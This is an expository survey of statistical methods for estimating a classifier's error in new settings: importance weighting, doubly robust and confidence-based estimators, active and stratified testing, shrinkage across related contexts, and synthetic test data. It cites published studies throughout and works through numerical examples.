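Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, address this problem by estimating the weights from a short summary of each input. They use the labelled source data to learn summaries that keep what is relevant to the label. For full inputs with p measurements each and distributions of smoothness β, they prove an upper bound on the error that shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−β/(2β + p)). With summaries of d numbers, d replaces p. If β is 2, halving the bound would take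 an impossible 2⁵² times as much data with 100 measurements per input, but only about 23 times as much with summaries of 5 numbers.

Jiao and colleagues compared four versions of their method for training classifiers for a new setting on six data sets, and the full version had the highest average accuracy. To measure the error of a finished classifier, the summary has to include whatever affects that classifier's mistakes, as well as whatever affects the label. If the logo confuses the detector, a summary without the logo will give the wrong estimate of the error.

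### Correcting the weights with a model of the mistakes

A tester can also estimate err_φ without weights, by fitting a model ê(x) of the probability that the classifier is wrong on x and averaging it over the unlabelled context inputs. This fails if the model is wrong, just as weighting fails if the weights are wrong. A doubly robust estimate combines the two:

estimate = (1/n)·Σ ρ̂(xᵢ)·[mᵢ − ê(xᵢ)] + (1/N)·Σ ê(xⱼ).

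The second sum averages the model's predictions over N context inputs. The first uses the n labelled source examples to correct them, with estimated weights ρ̂. If ρ̂ and ê come from separate data, the average error of the estimate is

Σ q(x)·[ρ̂(x) − ρ(x)]·[e(x) − ê(x)].

Each term multiplies an error in the weights by an error in the model, so the estimate is right on average if either the weights or the model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the product is usually smaller than either error alone. Suppose the van company underestimates the weight of night pictures as 5 and overestimates the weight of day pictures as 5/9. Weighting alone would then give 7%. If its model also puts the error at night at 10% instead of 12%, the model alone would give 7.6%. The doubly robust estimate would be 8.6%, closer to the true 9% than either.

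Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, gave the first finite-sample guarantee for this approach. Earlier results held only as sample size approached infinity. They use the approach to train a predictor of a numerical outcome. Their bound on the predictor's excess error includes four times the product of the typical error in the weights and the typical error in the initial model, plus terms that shrink as both samples grow. The bound also assumes that the estimated weights have a maximum, and it weakens as that maximum rises. Double robustness therefore protects against moderate errors in the weights but cannot make up for source data that barely covers the context.

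Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, connect the same idea to methods that fill in missing labels with a model's predictions and then use labelled examples to correct for the model's errors. They extend these methods to the true and false positive rates, which testers need when a missed pedestrian matters more than a false alarm. Under covariate shift, they distinguish between the error rates in the labelled population, the unlabelled population and the two combined. A tester who wants err_φ needs the rate in the unlabelled population, and an estimate of the combined rate could be far off if most of the data come from the source.

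Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, avoid weights because weighting works poorly when the source and context overlap little. They fit a model of the labels to the training data and use it to generate artificial labels for the training inputs and the context inputs. They then retrain the predictor on the artificial training labels, measure its error on the artificial context labels, and average over many repetitions. In a simulation with 50 measurements and 100 training examples, this method predicted the error in a shifted context better than cross-validation did. However, they used a linear model both to generate the simulated data and to estimate the error. A real tester would not know the right form of model, and the estimate depends more on that choice when the source data are sparser.

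### Estimates from unlabelled inputs and the classifier's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability for each label, and the highest is the classifier's confidence. If confidence were always accurate, a tester could estimate the error in any context by averaging one minus the confidence over unlabelled inputs. But modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and adjusting their confidence to be accurate on the source does not keep it accurate elsewhere.

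Two simple methods use labelled source data to correct for this. The difference of confidences method adds the fall in average confidence between the source and the context to the source error. If the source error is 3% and average confidence falls from 95% to 90%, the estimate is 8%. Average thresholded confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), uses a cut-off instead. The tester chooses the cut-off so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error, which is 3% in this example. If 9% of the context inputs fall below it, the estimated error is 9%. The cut-off can apply to the highest probability or to a score based on all the probabilities.

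Garg and colleagues compared these methods with a simple form of importance weighting based on the classifier's confidence. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The last three rows cover broad categories made up of many narrower types, such as species. "New types" means the test pictures showed types that were not in the training data.

| Test data | Importance weighting | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
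|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same types | 11.1 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new types | 27.0 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new types | 31.5 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row. But while a gap of 0.8 points is small enough for most purposes, a gap of 18 points could make a poor classifier look usable. The gaps were largest when the context contained kinds of input the classifier had not been trained on, and such inputs are often why a tester is worried about a context.

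Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improve these methods by setting a separate cut-off or correction for each label the classifier can give. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common labels and underconfident about rare ones, so using one correction for all labels makes confidence less accurate for some of them. Across 197 shifts, separate corrections reduced the average gap from 6.6 to 5.8 points, and the best single method's gap from 4.5 to 2.9. Nearly all these shifts were artificial corruptions of small photographs, and only seven were collections of skin photographs from other institutions.

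Accuracy was also easier to estimate than more specific measures. For sensitivity, the share of a label's true cases that the classifier finds, the average gap was still 15 points after the improvement. When the context contained only the two rarest labels, the average gap in estimated accuracy fell from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is too large for a decision about safety.

Another method trains two copies of a classifier with different random settings and uses the share of inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error. Its theory requires well-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, found that the method can rank results well even when this condition fails. Calibration was much worse on RxRx1, a collection of cell images, than on artistic versions of ImageNet objects, but the correlation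 between the predicted and true rankings was higher (0.979 against 0.926). A developer can use a correct ranking to choose between classifiers, but a regulator cannot learn from it whether the error is 2% or 20%.

### What unlabelled data cannot confirm

All the methods so far need some link between the labels in the source and the labels in the context. Unlabelled inputs from the context cannot confirm that the link exists.

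For example, suppose a screening test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 30% of people without it, and the classifier predicts disease whenever the test is positive. In the source, half the people have the disease, so 60% test positive and the classifier's error is 20%. In the context, 36% test positive.

Under covariate shift, a given test result is as likely to be wrong in the context as in the source. In the source, 25% of positive results and 12.5% of negative results are wrong, so the error in the context is 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5%, or 17%. But the disease may instead be rarer in the context, while the test still misses 10% of sick people and wrongly flags 30% of healthy people. Statisticians call this label shift. A positive rate of 36% then means that 10% of people have the disease, and the error is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30%, or 28%. Both explanations fit the labelled source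 data and the unlabelled context data exactly.

Garg and colleagues proved the general result that, without restrictions on the classifier, these data determine the error only if the assumptions about the shift determine the label probabilities in the context. This result also applies to thresholded confidence, and they describe artificial cases in which it overestimates accuracy. Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that they make the distribution of inputs more certain but cannot show which labels go with the inputs.

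Collecting a different kind of data can avoid the need to choose a type of shift. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a training method that uses two unlabelled collections from the context with different proportions of positive cases. Comparing the two gives some information about the labels that a single collection cannot. For the screening test, the collections could be patients from two clinics with different rates of the disease, as long as sick patients at one clinic resemble sick patients at the other, and the same is true of healthy patients.

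Even when covariate shift holds, a classifier's error in the source may guarantee nothing about its error in the context. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with numbered points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the context contains only the even-numbered points, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both, so none can have different label probabilities in the two places. The points can be so close together that the two distributions are almost identical under any test that compares intervals. Yet a classifier that always answers 0 makes no errors in the source and is wrong on every point in the context.

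They use this construction to prove that no learning method can succeed in every such case. For any method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled context data, the context can be labelled so that the method has at least an even chance of producing a classifier with an error of 50% or more. This holds even if covariate shift holds and some simple classifier does well in both places. The same reasoning applies to measuring error. If a classifier's error may be 0% or 100% and the available data look the same either way, any estimate is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases.

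The example is artificial, but photographs raise a similar problem. A tester will almost never find the same photograph in both collections, so they cannot check directly whether its label probabilities are unchanged. They have to assume that similar photographs have similar labels, and decide what counts as similar. Ben-David and colleagues note that a tiny amount of overlap would not change their results, which fits the effective sample sizes above. An input that is a million times rarer in the source than in the context meets the formal requirement, but the tester will probably never see it in the source data.

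Some limited conclusions hold without these assumptions. Suppose 10% of the vans' pictures will show snow, the source has no snow, and the weighted error for the other 90% is 9%. The error in the whole context is then between 8.1%, if the detector makes no mistakes in snow, and 18.1%, if it is always wrong there. If experts correctly judge that label probabilities for any input differ by at most 5 percentage points between the source and the context, the true error is within 5 points of what covariate shift implies, apart from sampling error. These ranges are often wide, but they show how much of the answer comes from data and how much from judgement.

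### Declining to classify unfamiliar inputs

A developer who cannot measure a classifier's error on unfamiliar inputs can limit how often it answers them. A classifier is called conservative if it refuses inputs that are much more common in the context than in the source.

Suppose the classifier answers input x with probability π(x) and otherwise passes it to a person. The share of context inputs that it answers wrongly is

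Σ p(x)·π(x)·e(x) = Σ q(x)·[ρ(x)·π(x)]·e(x).

If ρ(x)·π(x) never exceeds some number d, this share is at most d times the source error, wherever the mistakes fall. The rule that answers as many inputs as possible within this limit is

π(x) = min(1, d/ρ(x)).

With d = 1, the van company's detector would answer every day picture and one in seven night pictures, or 40% of all pictures. Wrong answers could make up at most 3% of all pictures, the same as the source error. The actual share would be 1.8%, or 4.5% of the pictures it answered. Raising d to 3 would let it answer 60% of pictures but would raise the limit on wrong answers to 9%.

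The best value of d depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a mistake. If passing a picture to a person is a tenth as bad as a mistake, setting d to 1/3 minimises the worst possible total loss. The detector then answers all day pictures and one in 21 night pictures. If a refusal is more than 0.3 times as bad as a mistake, answering every picture is best by the same criterion.

The guarantee assumes covariate shift and accurate weights for individual inputs, so it has the same weaknesses as the weighted estimate. The rule also requires a person or a safe fallback to handle refusals, which a moving vehicle may not have. Irrelevant details in the inputs can make the rule useless. If every input includes the date, all future inputs are impossible under the source distribution, and the classifier would refuse them all.

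## How can a small set of real examples be made to go further?

Reweighted data from elsewhere gives the right error estimate only if the label probabilities are the same in the context. A tester can check this only with labelled examples from the context, and usually has few of them. Choosing carefully which inputs to label makes each label more informative, and results from similar contexts can make up for some of the missing examples.

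### Dividing a labelling budget

Suppose a tester has 10,000 unlabelled pictures from the context and can afford to label 100. In a random selection, most labels go to easy pictures that the classifier almost always gets right, and the tester learns little from them. Stratified sampling instead sorts the pictures into groups called strata, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the stratum:

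estimate = Σ (N_h/N)·r_h.

Here N is the total number of pictures, N_h is the number in stratum h, and r_h is the fraction of that stratum's sample that the classifier gets wrong. The estimate is unbiased however the tester divides the labels among the strata, as long as every stratum gets at least one.

Jerzy Neyman published the best way to divide labels among strata in 1934. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to N_h·S_h, where N_h is the stratum's size and S_h is the standard deviation of its results. If the classifier's error rate in a stratum is e_h, then S_h is √(e_h(1 − e_h)). S_h is largest when the classifier is wrong half the time, and zero when it is always right or always wrong.

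Suppose the classifier is confident about 8,000 of the pictures and wrong on 1% of them, and unsure about the other 2,000 and wrong on 40%. The overall error is 8.8%. With 100 labels, Neyman's rule assigns 45 to the confident pictures and 55 to the unsure ones, for a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Labeling 100 pictures at random gives a standard error of 2.8 points, and random selection would need about 255 labels to match Neyman's rule. Dividing the 100 labels in proportion to group size, 80 and 20, gives 2.4 points.

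The tester has to guess S_h before labelling anything, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise. If the tester thought the classifier was wrong on only one in 10,000 of the confident pictures, Neyman's rule would assign those pictures just 8 labels. The standard error would then be 3.0 points, which is larger than with random selection.

The benefit of stratified sampling varies widely in practice. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated an image classifier's accuracy on many tasks, using ten strata based on the predicted chance of a correct answer. Stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as random selection on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and about five times as efficient on photographs of cars, but no more efficient on a third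 collection.

Dividing the labels by stratum size was never worse than random selection. Neyman's rule was sometimes worse, because it gave too few labels to pictures with confident but unreliable predictions. It became dependable once Fogliato and colleagues used a stronger classifier's predictions and calibrated them, but the calibration used labels for half of each data set, which a tester with a small budget would not have. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that the predictions may be poor on inputs unlike the training data, so dividing by size is the safer choice in an unfamiliar context.

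A tester who labels in stages can estimate S_h from the labels collected so far. *TS-Neyman* (2026) presents a method that draws plausible values of S_h given those labels and uses them to choose which stratum to label from next. Strata whose S_h is still uncertain therefore continue to get some labels.

### Giving each input its own chance of selection

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, do without strata and select each input x with its own probability q(x). Inputs that the classifier probably gets wrong have a higher chance of selection, so the plain share of mistakes would be too high. Dividing by q(x) corrects this:

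estimate = [Σ mᵢ/q(xᵢ)] / [Σ 1/q(xᵢ)],

where mᵢ is again 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The factors 1/q(xᵢ) are importance weights, but the tester chose q and so knows them exactly. The labels also come from the context itself, so the method does not have to assume covariate shift.

The best q(x) is proportional to the typical distance between mᵢ and the error being estimated. An input with probability e(x) of a mistake has an average squared distance of e(x)(1 − err_φ)² + (1 − e(x))err_φ². Simplifying this and taking the square root gives

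q(x) ∝ √((1 − 2·err_φ)·e(x) + err_φ²).

The formula contains the unknown error, so Sawade and colleagues estimate e(x) and err_φ from the classifier's predicted probabilities. If those probabilities were accurate in the example above, each picture in the unsure group would be about 4.6 times as likely to be labeled as each picture in the confident group. With 100 labels, the standard error would be 2.2 points, better than random selection but worse than the 1.8 points from Neyman's stratified sampling. Stratified sampling does better here because it fixes the number of labels in each group, while this method leaves that number to chance.

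One test of the method used a spam filter trained on emails received up to February 2008 and applied to later ones, where its error was 2.45%. Labelling 70 emails chosen by the method estimated this error about as accurately as labelling 200 random ones. The method failed with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each piece of evidence as independent and can be extremely confident when wrong. The method rarely selected these confident mistakes, so random selection gave better estimates.

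The 95% confidence intervals were narrower than those from random selection, but they contained the true error less than 95% of the time, especially in small samples. If a sample contains no mistakes, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though 70 random examples without a mistake would show only that the error is probably below about 4%.

### Finding confident mistakes with a second model

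A classifier's confidence is a poor way to find the mistakes it makes with high confidence. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the labels. The method selects each input for labeling with probability proportional to the surrogate's estimate of how likely the classifier is to be wrong. The surrogate can be retrained after each new label.

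They never select the same input twice, which changes the weights. The m-th of M labels gets the weight

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)]·[1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1],

where q is the probability of selecting that input from the N − m + 1 that were still unlabelled. If all of these were equally likely, the weight is 1. If an input had half that chance, its weight is nearly 2 as long as the pool is much larger than the budget. The estimate is the average of v_m times the loss. If the tester eventually labels the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the exact error on the pool.

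Kossen and colleagues used surrogates made of several neural networks. They needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of clothing pictures, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Most of these tests estimated a loss that penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but the savings were similar for plain accuracy on CIFAR-10.

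A harder test used a classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. Selecting test examples by the classifier's own uncertainty was then worse than selecting them at random. The best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler model than the neural network under test. A surrogate can be useful without being more accurate than the classifier, provided it makes different mistakes.

### Label savings for language models

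Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation when the system under test is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt and used that model as a fixed surrogate. On four text-classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels, the median squared error of the estimates was 32% lower than with random selection. Random selection would need roughly 47% more labels to match this accuracy. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked for testing a model with 70 billion.

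The surrogate was less useful for estimating the error directly, which is the method *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) proposed. That method replaces the missing labels with the surrogate's predictions, so the surrogate's mistakes carry over into the estimate. In active testing, a poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but not biased.

In one case, wrong labels made active testing do badly on a collection of film reviews when both the surrogate and the target were the 70-billion-parameter model. Berrada and colleagues examined the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75% were mislabelled. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. A tester who pays for only a few dozen labels should therefore spend some of the money on checking them.

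These tasks had a short list of possible answers, but most current language models write their answers out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that weighting individual examples no longer beat random selection for written answers. When a small surrogate model wrongly predicted which questions were hard for the target model, a few large weights dominated the estimate.

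They went back to strata. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and questions with similar amounts of disagreement among the ten answers go into the same stratum. Each of the five strata gets labels in proportion to

N_h·(√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75),

where p_h is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common one. The 0.75 guards against bad guesses by keeping the division close to proportional. No question can be more than about 1.7 times as likely to get a label as any other, apart from rounding.

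This saved 15% to 28% of the labels on four benchmarks. For GPT-5.4 on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 22 labels were as good as 30 random ones. In a separate test, the method reduced the squared error by 16.3% on average. Neyman's rule with the true S_h would have reduced it by 17.2%, so better guesses of S_h would add almost nothing. Larger savings would require strata that better separate the target's right answers from its wrong ones. All the questions had answers that a program could check, so the savings may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

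### Borrowing from related contexts

Choosing which inputs to label helps only if there are more inputs than the tester can label. If the tester has only 20 examples from a context, and all of them are labeled, any further information has to come from somewhere else.

Suppose a classifier makes 5 mistakes on those 20 examples. The observed error is 25%, with a standard error of nearly 10 points. The tester has also measured the error in many related contexts, such as other clinics, and found an average of 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points. An error of 25% would be unusual among them, so some of the excess over 10% is probably due to chance.

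Shrinkage moves the observed error towards the group average, and moves it further when the context has fewer examples. If the errors of the related contexts follow a beta distribution, a common family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, knowing their mean m and standard deviation s is worth

k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

extra examples with an error of m. Here k is 0.09/0.0025 − 1, or 35, and 10% of 35 is 3.5 mistakes. The pooled estimate is (5 + 3.5)/(20 + 35), or about 15%. Its uncertainty is about 5 points, half that of the raw figure. With 200 examples and 50 mistakes, the same calculation would give 23%, because the context's own data would outweigh the rest.

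A single average ignores that some contexts resemble each other more than others. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) address this for medical classifiers that give each patient a risk score. They fit a statistical model of the score that depends on the patient's true outcome, demographic group and other measurements. They then simulate scores from the model and calculate error rates for each group. An estimate for Black men aged 39 to 52, for example, can draw on data from younger Black men and from white men of the same age.

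Miller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated heart-risk task, using a population of five million to calculate the true values. With a sample of 10,000, at least one version of the method was more accurate on average than using each group's own data, in all six settings. But a version that treated the effects of race, age and sex as additive did worse than using each group's own data when those effects interacted. They could detect this failure by comparing each version's predictions on held-out data with those of a model fitted to one group alone. They advise using the group's own data when the pooled model predicts worse than the single-group model.

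*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) compared several pooling methods on hospital records of diabetes patients. Samples of 5,000 patients contained 32 groups defined by race, age and sex. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Simple shrinkage was much more accurate than both the raw figures and model-based metrics, especially for small groups. The model-based metrics also had confidence intervals that were too narrow. The paper's own regression method did about as well as simple shrinkage, and its intervals were reliable and up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

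### When pooling hides a bad context

Shrinkage reduces the average error of the estimates across many contexts, but it can make the estimate for an unusual context worse. If the true error rate in the example were 30%, the pooled estimate would average only 17% with 20 examples, 25% with 100 and 29% with 500. With 20 examples, the pooled estimate has a smaller typical error than the raw figure if the true error rate is between about 4% and 24%, and a larger one outside that range.

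This matters because testers often single out a context for a reason. If the 20 examples come from the only clinic with an old camera, other clinics' results are a poor guide, and the calculation cannot account for the camera. A regulator who rejects classifiers with error rates above 20% would reject this one on the raw figure and accept it on the pooled one. If the true error rate were 10%, five or more mistakes in 20 would occur only about 4% of the time, which is a good reason to collect more examples before deciding.

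Pooling can also erase differences between contexts. Testers usually have to estimate the standard deviation between contexts from the same small samples. If the observed errors vary no more than chance would explain, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and every context gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in the share of readmitted patients that the classifier missed, but they attribute this to small samples and do not treat it as evidence of equal performance. Testers who report a pooled estimate should also give the context's own counts.

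### Predicting error from light, weather and other conditions

If a classifier's error depends on conditions that a tester can measure, results from tested conditions may predict its error in a new mixture of them. In their pedestrian-detection study, O'Brien and colleagues made such predictions by averaging the miss rates in 60 small contexts, weighted by how often each would occur. The main design problem was choosing which conditions to use. They ranked conditions by how much information each gave about whether the detector missed a pedestrian, minus the information it shared with conditions already chosen. They then split the test data in half 50 times and predicted the miss rate in one half from the other. Predictions based on three conditions had the smallest average error, 0.63 percentage points.

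Four new mixtures, defined by day or night and by small or large groups of pedestrians, were a harder test. The detector found between 47% and 87% of pedestrians, depending on the mixture, so an overall average would have been a poor prediction. The test data included 11,169 pedestrians outside the road but only 484 in it, an average of about 16 for each of the 30 contexts in the road. Many of those contexts had no examples, and counting them as certain misses made all the predictions for pedestrians in the road too pessimistic. Shrinkage would give less extreme estimates for the empty contexts, but the predictions would lose the safety margin that this pessimism provides.

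The margin did not carry over reliably to other cameras and cities. The predictions were too pessimistic for JAAD, a collection from North America and Europe, but too optimistic for Cityscapes, a collection from German cities.

Dividing conditions into separate boxes ignores the similarity between neighbouring boxes. A Gaussian process uses that similarity by assuming that similar inputs have correlated errors. For a new input, it gives a predicted error and a standard deviation. Suppose one known image has an error of 1 metre and nothing else is known. If a new image has a correlation of 0.8 with it, the predicted error is 0.8 metres, and the standard deviation falls to 60% of its value before the known image was used. At a correlation of 0.1, the predicted error is 0.1 metres and the standard deviation hardly falls.

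Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, applied this method to a neural network that helps an unmanned aircraft taxi along a runway by using camera images to estimate its distance from the centre line. Although the estimate is a number rather than a category, a tester can count any error above a chosen limit as a mistake and use the Gaussian process to calculate the probability of one.

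All the images came from a flight simulator that let the researchers change the weather and the time of day. They trained the network on images from clear weather at noon and ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons. They used 600 of these to fit the Gaussian process, which compared images by features inside the network and did not use weather or time directly. On the remaining images, 68% of the network's errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. The expected figures are 68% and 95%, so errors more than two standard deviations from the prediction were nearly twice as common as they should have been.

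The standard deviations were noticeably larger for fog at noon and clear weather at 6 p.m., neither of which was in the 600 images. They were also large for about the first 350 images of one run in clear weather at noon, and some actual errors in that stretch fell outside the two-standard-deviation band. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that the 600 images included too few examples of that part of the runway environment.

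Anyone using such a model has to read the standard deviation along with the prediction. Far from the known images, this Gaussian process returns to its starting assumption of zero expected error, so the predicted error alone would make the network look most accurate where there is the least evidence. A tester would still need foggy images with known distances to measure the network's error in fog.

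## Can a generative model supply the missing test examples?

Pooling adjusts a context's error rate using results from similar contexts. A tester can also use the same data to fit a generative model, a program that learns which combinations of measurements and labels occur in real examples and then draws new ones at random. With 20 real examples from a context, the tester can draw 20,000 synthetic ones, run the classifier on them and count the mistakes.

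### How 3S Testing works

3S Testing uses a generative model to supply missing test examples for tabular data, such as medical or bank records. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* for evaluating models on small subgroups and on populations that differ from the test set.

The tester first fits a generator to the whole real test set. The generator should be conditional, so that the tester can fix some columns, such as race and sex, and have it fill in the rest, including the label. To test a subgroup, the tester fixes the columns that define it. To test a different population, the tester draws the columns known to differ, such as age, from their new distribution. The classifier then labels the generated records, and the tester counts how often its labels differ from the generated ones. No expert checks the generated labels, so each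 error counted is a disagreement between the classifier and the generator.

A single generator may be a poor fit, so the tester can train several from different random starting points and repeat the test with each. The average result plus or minus two standard deviations gives an interval. In trials on five data sets, intervals from five or ten generators were narrower than intervals from resampling the real test data, and they contained the true value more often. But all the generators learn from the same test set. If that set is unrepresentative, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the spread between their results won't reflect this error.

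### What a generator can add without new observations

The main objection to synthetic test data is that they contain no new observations. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a version of this. Let θ be the unknown quantity, X the real data and S the synthetic data. The probability of seeing both is

P(X, S | θ) = P(X | θ)·P(S | X).

The last factor does not contain θ, because the generator's only information about the world comes from X. So once the tester has X, S provides no further evidence about θ. Dale and colleagues compare this with resampling, where copying the same 20 examples a million times cannot shrink the standard error.

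The theorem doesn't rule out a gain if the generator also learned from other data, because its examples can then carry information from those data, though never more than the data contain.

Van Breugel and colleagues accept that their generator adds no information, but they argue that the usual estimate wastes information already in the test set by ignoring every record outside the subgroup. A generator fitted to 2,000 people can use all of them to learn how income depends on education, then apply that pattern to a subgroup of 20. This helps if the pattern is about the same in the subgroup. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes this as trading variance for bias, and notes that drawing more synthetic samples cannot remove the error that comes from the generator itself.

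A small calculation shows when the trade pays. Suppose the classifier's true error in a subgroup is 20%. The share of mistakes on n real examples is right on average, and its mean squared error is 0.2 × 0.8/n, or 0.16/n. With unlimited generated examples, the mean squared error is

b² + v,

where b is the generator's bias and v is the variance that comes from fitting it to a limited real sample. If the bias is 5 percentage points and the standard deviation is 3, the typical error of the synthetic estimate is √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 points. Twenty real examples have a typical error of 8.9 points, so the generator wins. The two methods are equally accurate at 47 real examples, and with 200 the real data are off by only 2.8 points.

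A tester who treated 10,000 generated examples as real would report a standard error of about 0.4 points, even though the typical error is still 5.8 points. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which standard analyses of synthetic data had this problem in practice, giving biased results and badly miscalibrated confidence intervals.

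The tester does not know the bias b. Detecting a bias of 5 points with any confidence takes a real sample with a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is 256 examples in this case, and a sample that large already gives a better estimate than the generator does. The tester can check the generator's bias in large groups, but the bias may differ in small ones.

Bias in the generator is especially dangerous when the classifier shares it. Suppose a disease looks different in older patients, and both models were trained mainly on younger ones. The generator will produce examples of older patients whose disease looks the way it does in younger patients. The classifier will recognise it easily, so the synthetic test will miss the weakness the tester was looking for.

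### Small groups in census records

The calculation predicts that generated data should give better estimates in small groups and real data in large ones. Van Breugel and colleagues' results on Adult, a collection of census records, mostly fit this. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About 2,100 real records formed the test set, and 19,600 others supplied the reference values. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and reference accuracy for one type of classifier (gradient-boosted trees) in five racial groups.

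| Group's share of the data | Generated records | Real test records |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 9% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Real records also gave more accurate estimates in the two largest groups for four of the other six classifiers. But the comparison favours the generator, because in this experiment it learned from the classifier's training set, which was four times as large as the test set.

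For groups defined by two characteristics at once, such as race and sex, the mean absolute error was 11.90 points with generated data and 20.29 with real test data, averaged over three classifiers. This is the paper's most striking subgroup result, but it is hard to interpret. The comparison left out groups with fewer than 100 real records. With 100 random records, chance alone produces an average error of at most about 4 points, so something other than small samples must account for most of the 20-point error with real data. Even the error with generated data, nearly 12 points, would be too large for most decisions.

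How well this works depends heavily on the generator. Van Breugel and colleagues used CTGAN, a neural network designed for tables, and compared it with two alternatives on the racial groups. Estimates from the alternatives were off by 16 to 38 points. CTGAN's estimates were within 3 points in four groups but off by 17.6 in the second largest, which had about 190 real test records. A random sample of that many real records would give an estimate off by less than 3 points on average. One of the alternatives had scored only slightly worse than CTGAN on standard measures of similarity to real data, so a good similarity score is weak evidence that a generator is safe to use for testing.

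### Predicting accuracy in another country

3S Testing produced its best results when the population changed. Van Breugel and colleagues trained seven classifiers on American prostate cancer records to predict which patients would die, then estimated the classifiers' accuracy on British patients. The estimates were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 when the accuracy on American patients was used unadjusted.

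The researchers assumed they knew the distributions of one to four features, such as age, for the British patients. They used the generator to fill in everything else, including who died, assuming that patients who match on those features are otherwise alike in the two countries. This assumption failed when only one feature was known. The researchers had also selected equal numbers of patients who died and who survived in each country, although 94% of the American patients survived. This removed any difference in death rates between the countries, which a tester without British outcomes could not have done.

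Resampling the American records to match the same British features gave a mean error of 0.180. Resampling relies on the same assumption as the generator, and van Breugel and colleagues attribute its larger error to having too few American records in the regions that mattered. Thresholded confidence, which uses complete British records without labels, had a still larger error of 0.249. The researchers suggest that the classifiers' confidence scores were unreliable because most of the classifiers were not neural networks.

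A second test used data from patients in southern Brazil to predict accuracy on Covid-19 patients in the north. Estimates from the generated data were off by 4.5 points on average, compared with 22.6 without adjustment. For the only neural network tested, though, the estimate from generated data was off by 17.8 points, compared with 3.3 for thresholded confidence.

### Hospital records and scans

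Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, extended the idea to intensive care. Their records contained hourly heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure for a patient's first 24 hours. One classifier predicted death and another a stay of more than three days. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

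They divided patients into 32 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity. In each subgroup, they computed the reference value from 80% of the patients and used the other 20% as a small real test set. The table gives the average error in AUROC for the small real sets and for their best generator, in two collections of hospital records.

| Records and prediction | Small real set | Generated patients | Subgroups where generated was better |
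|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, long stay | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |

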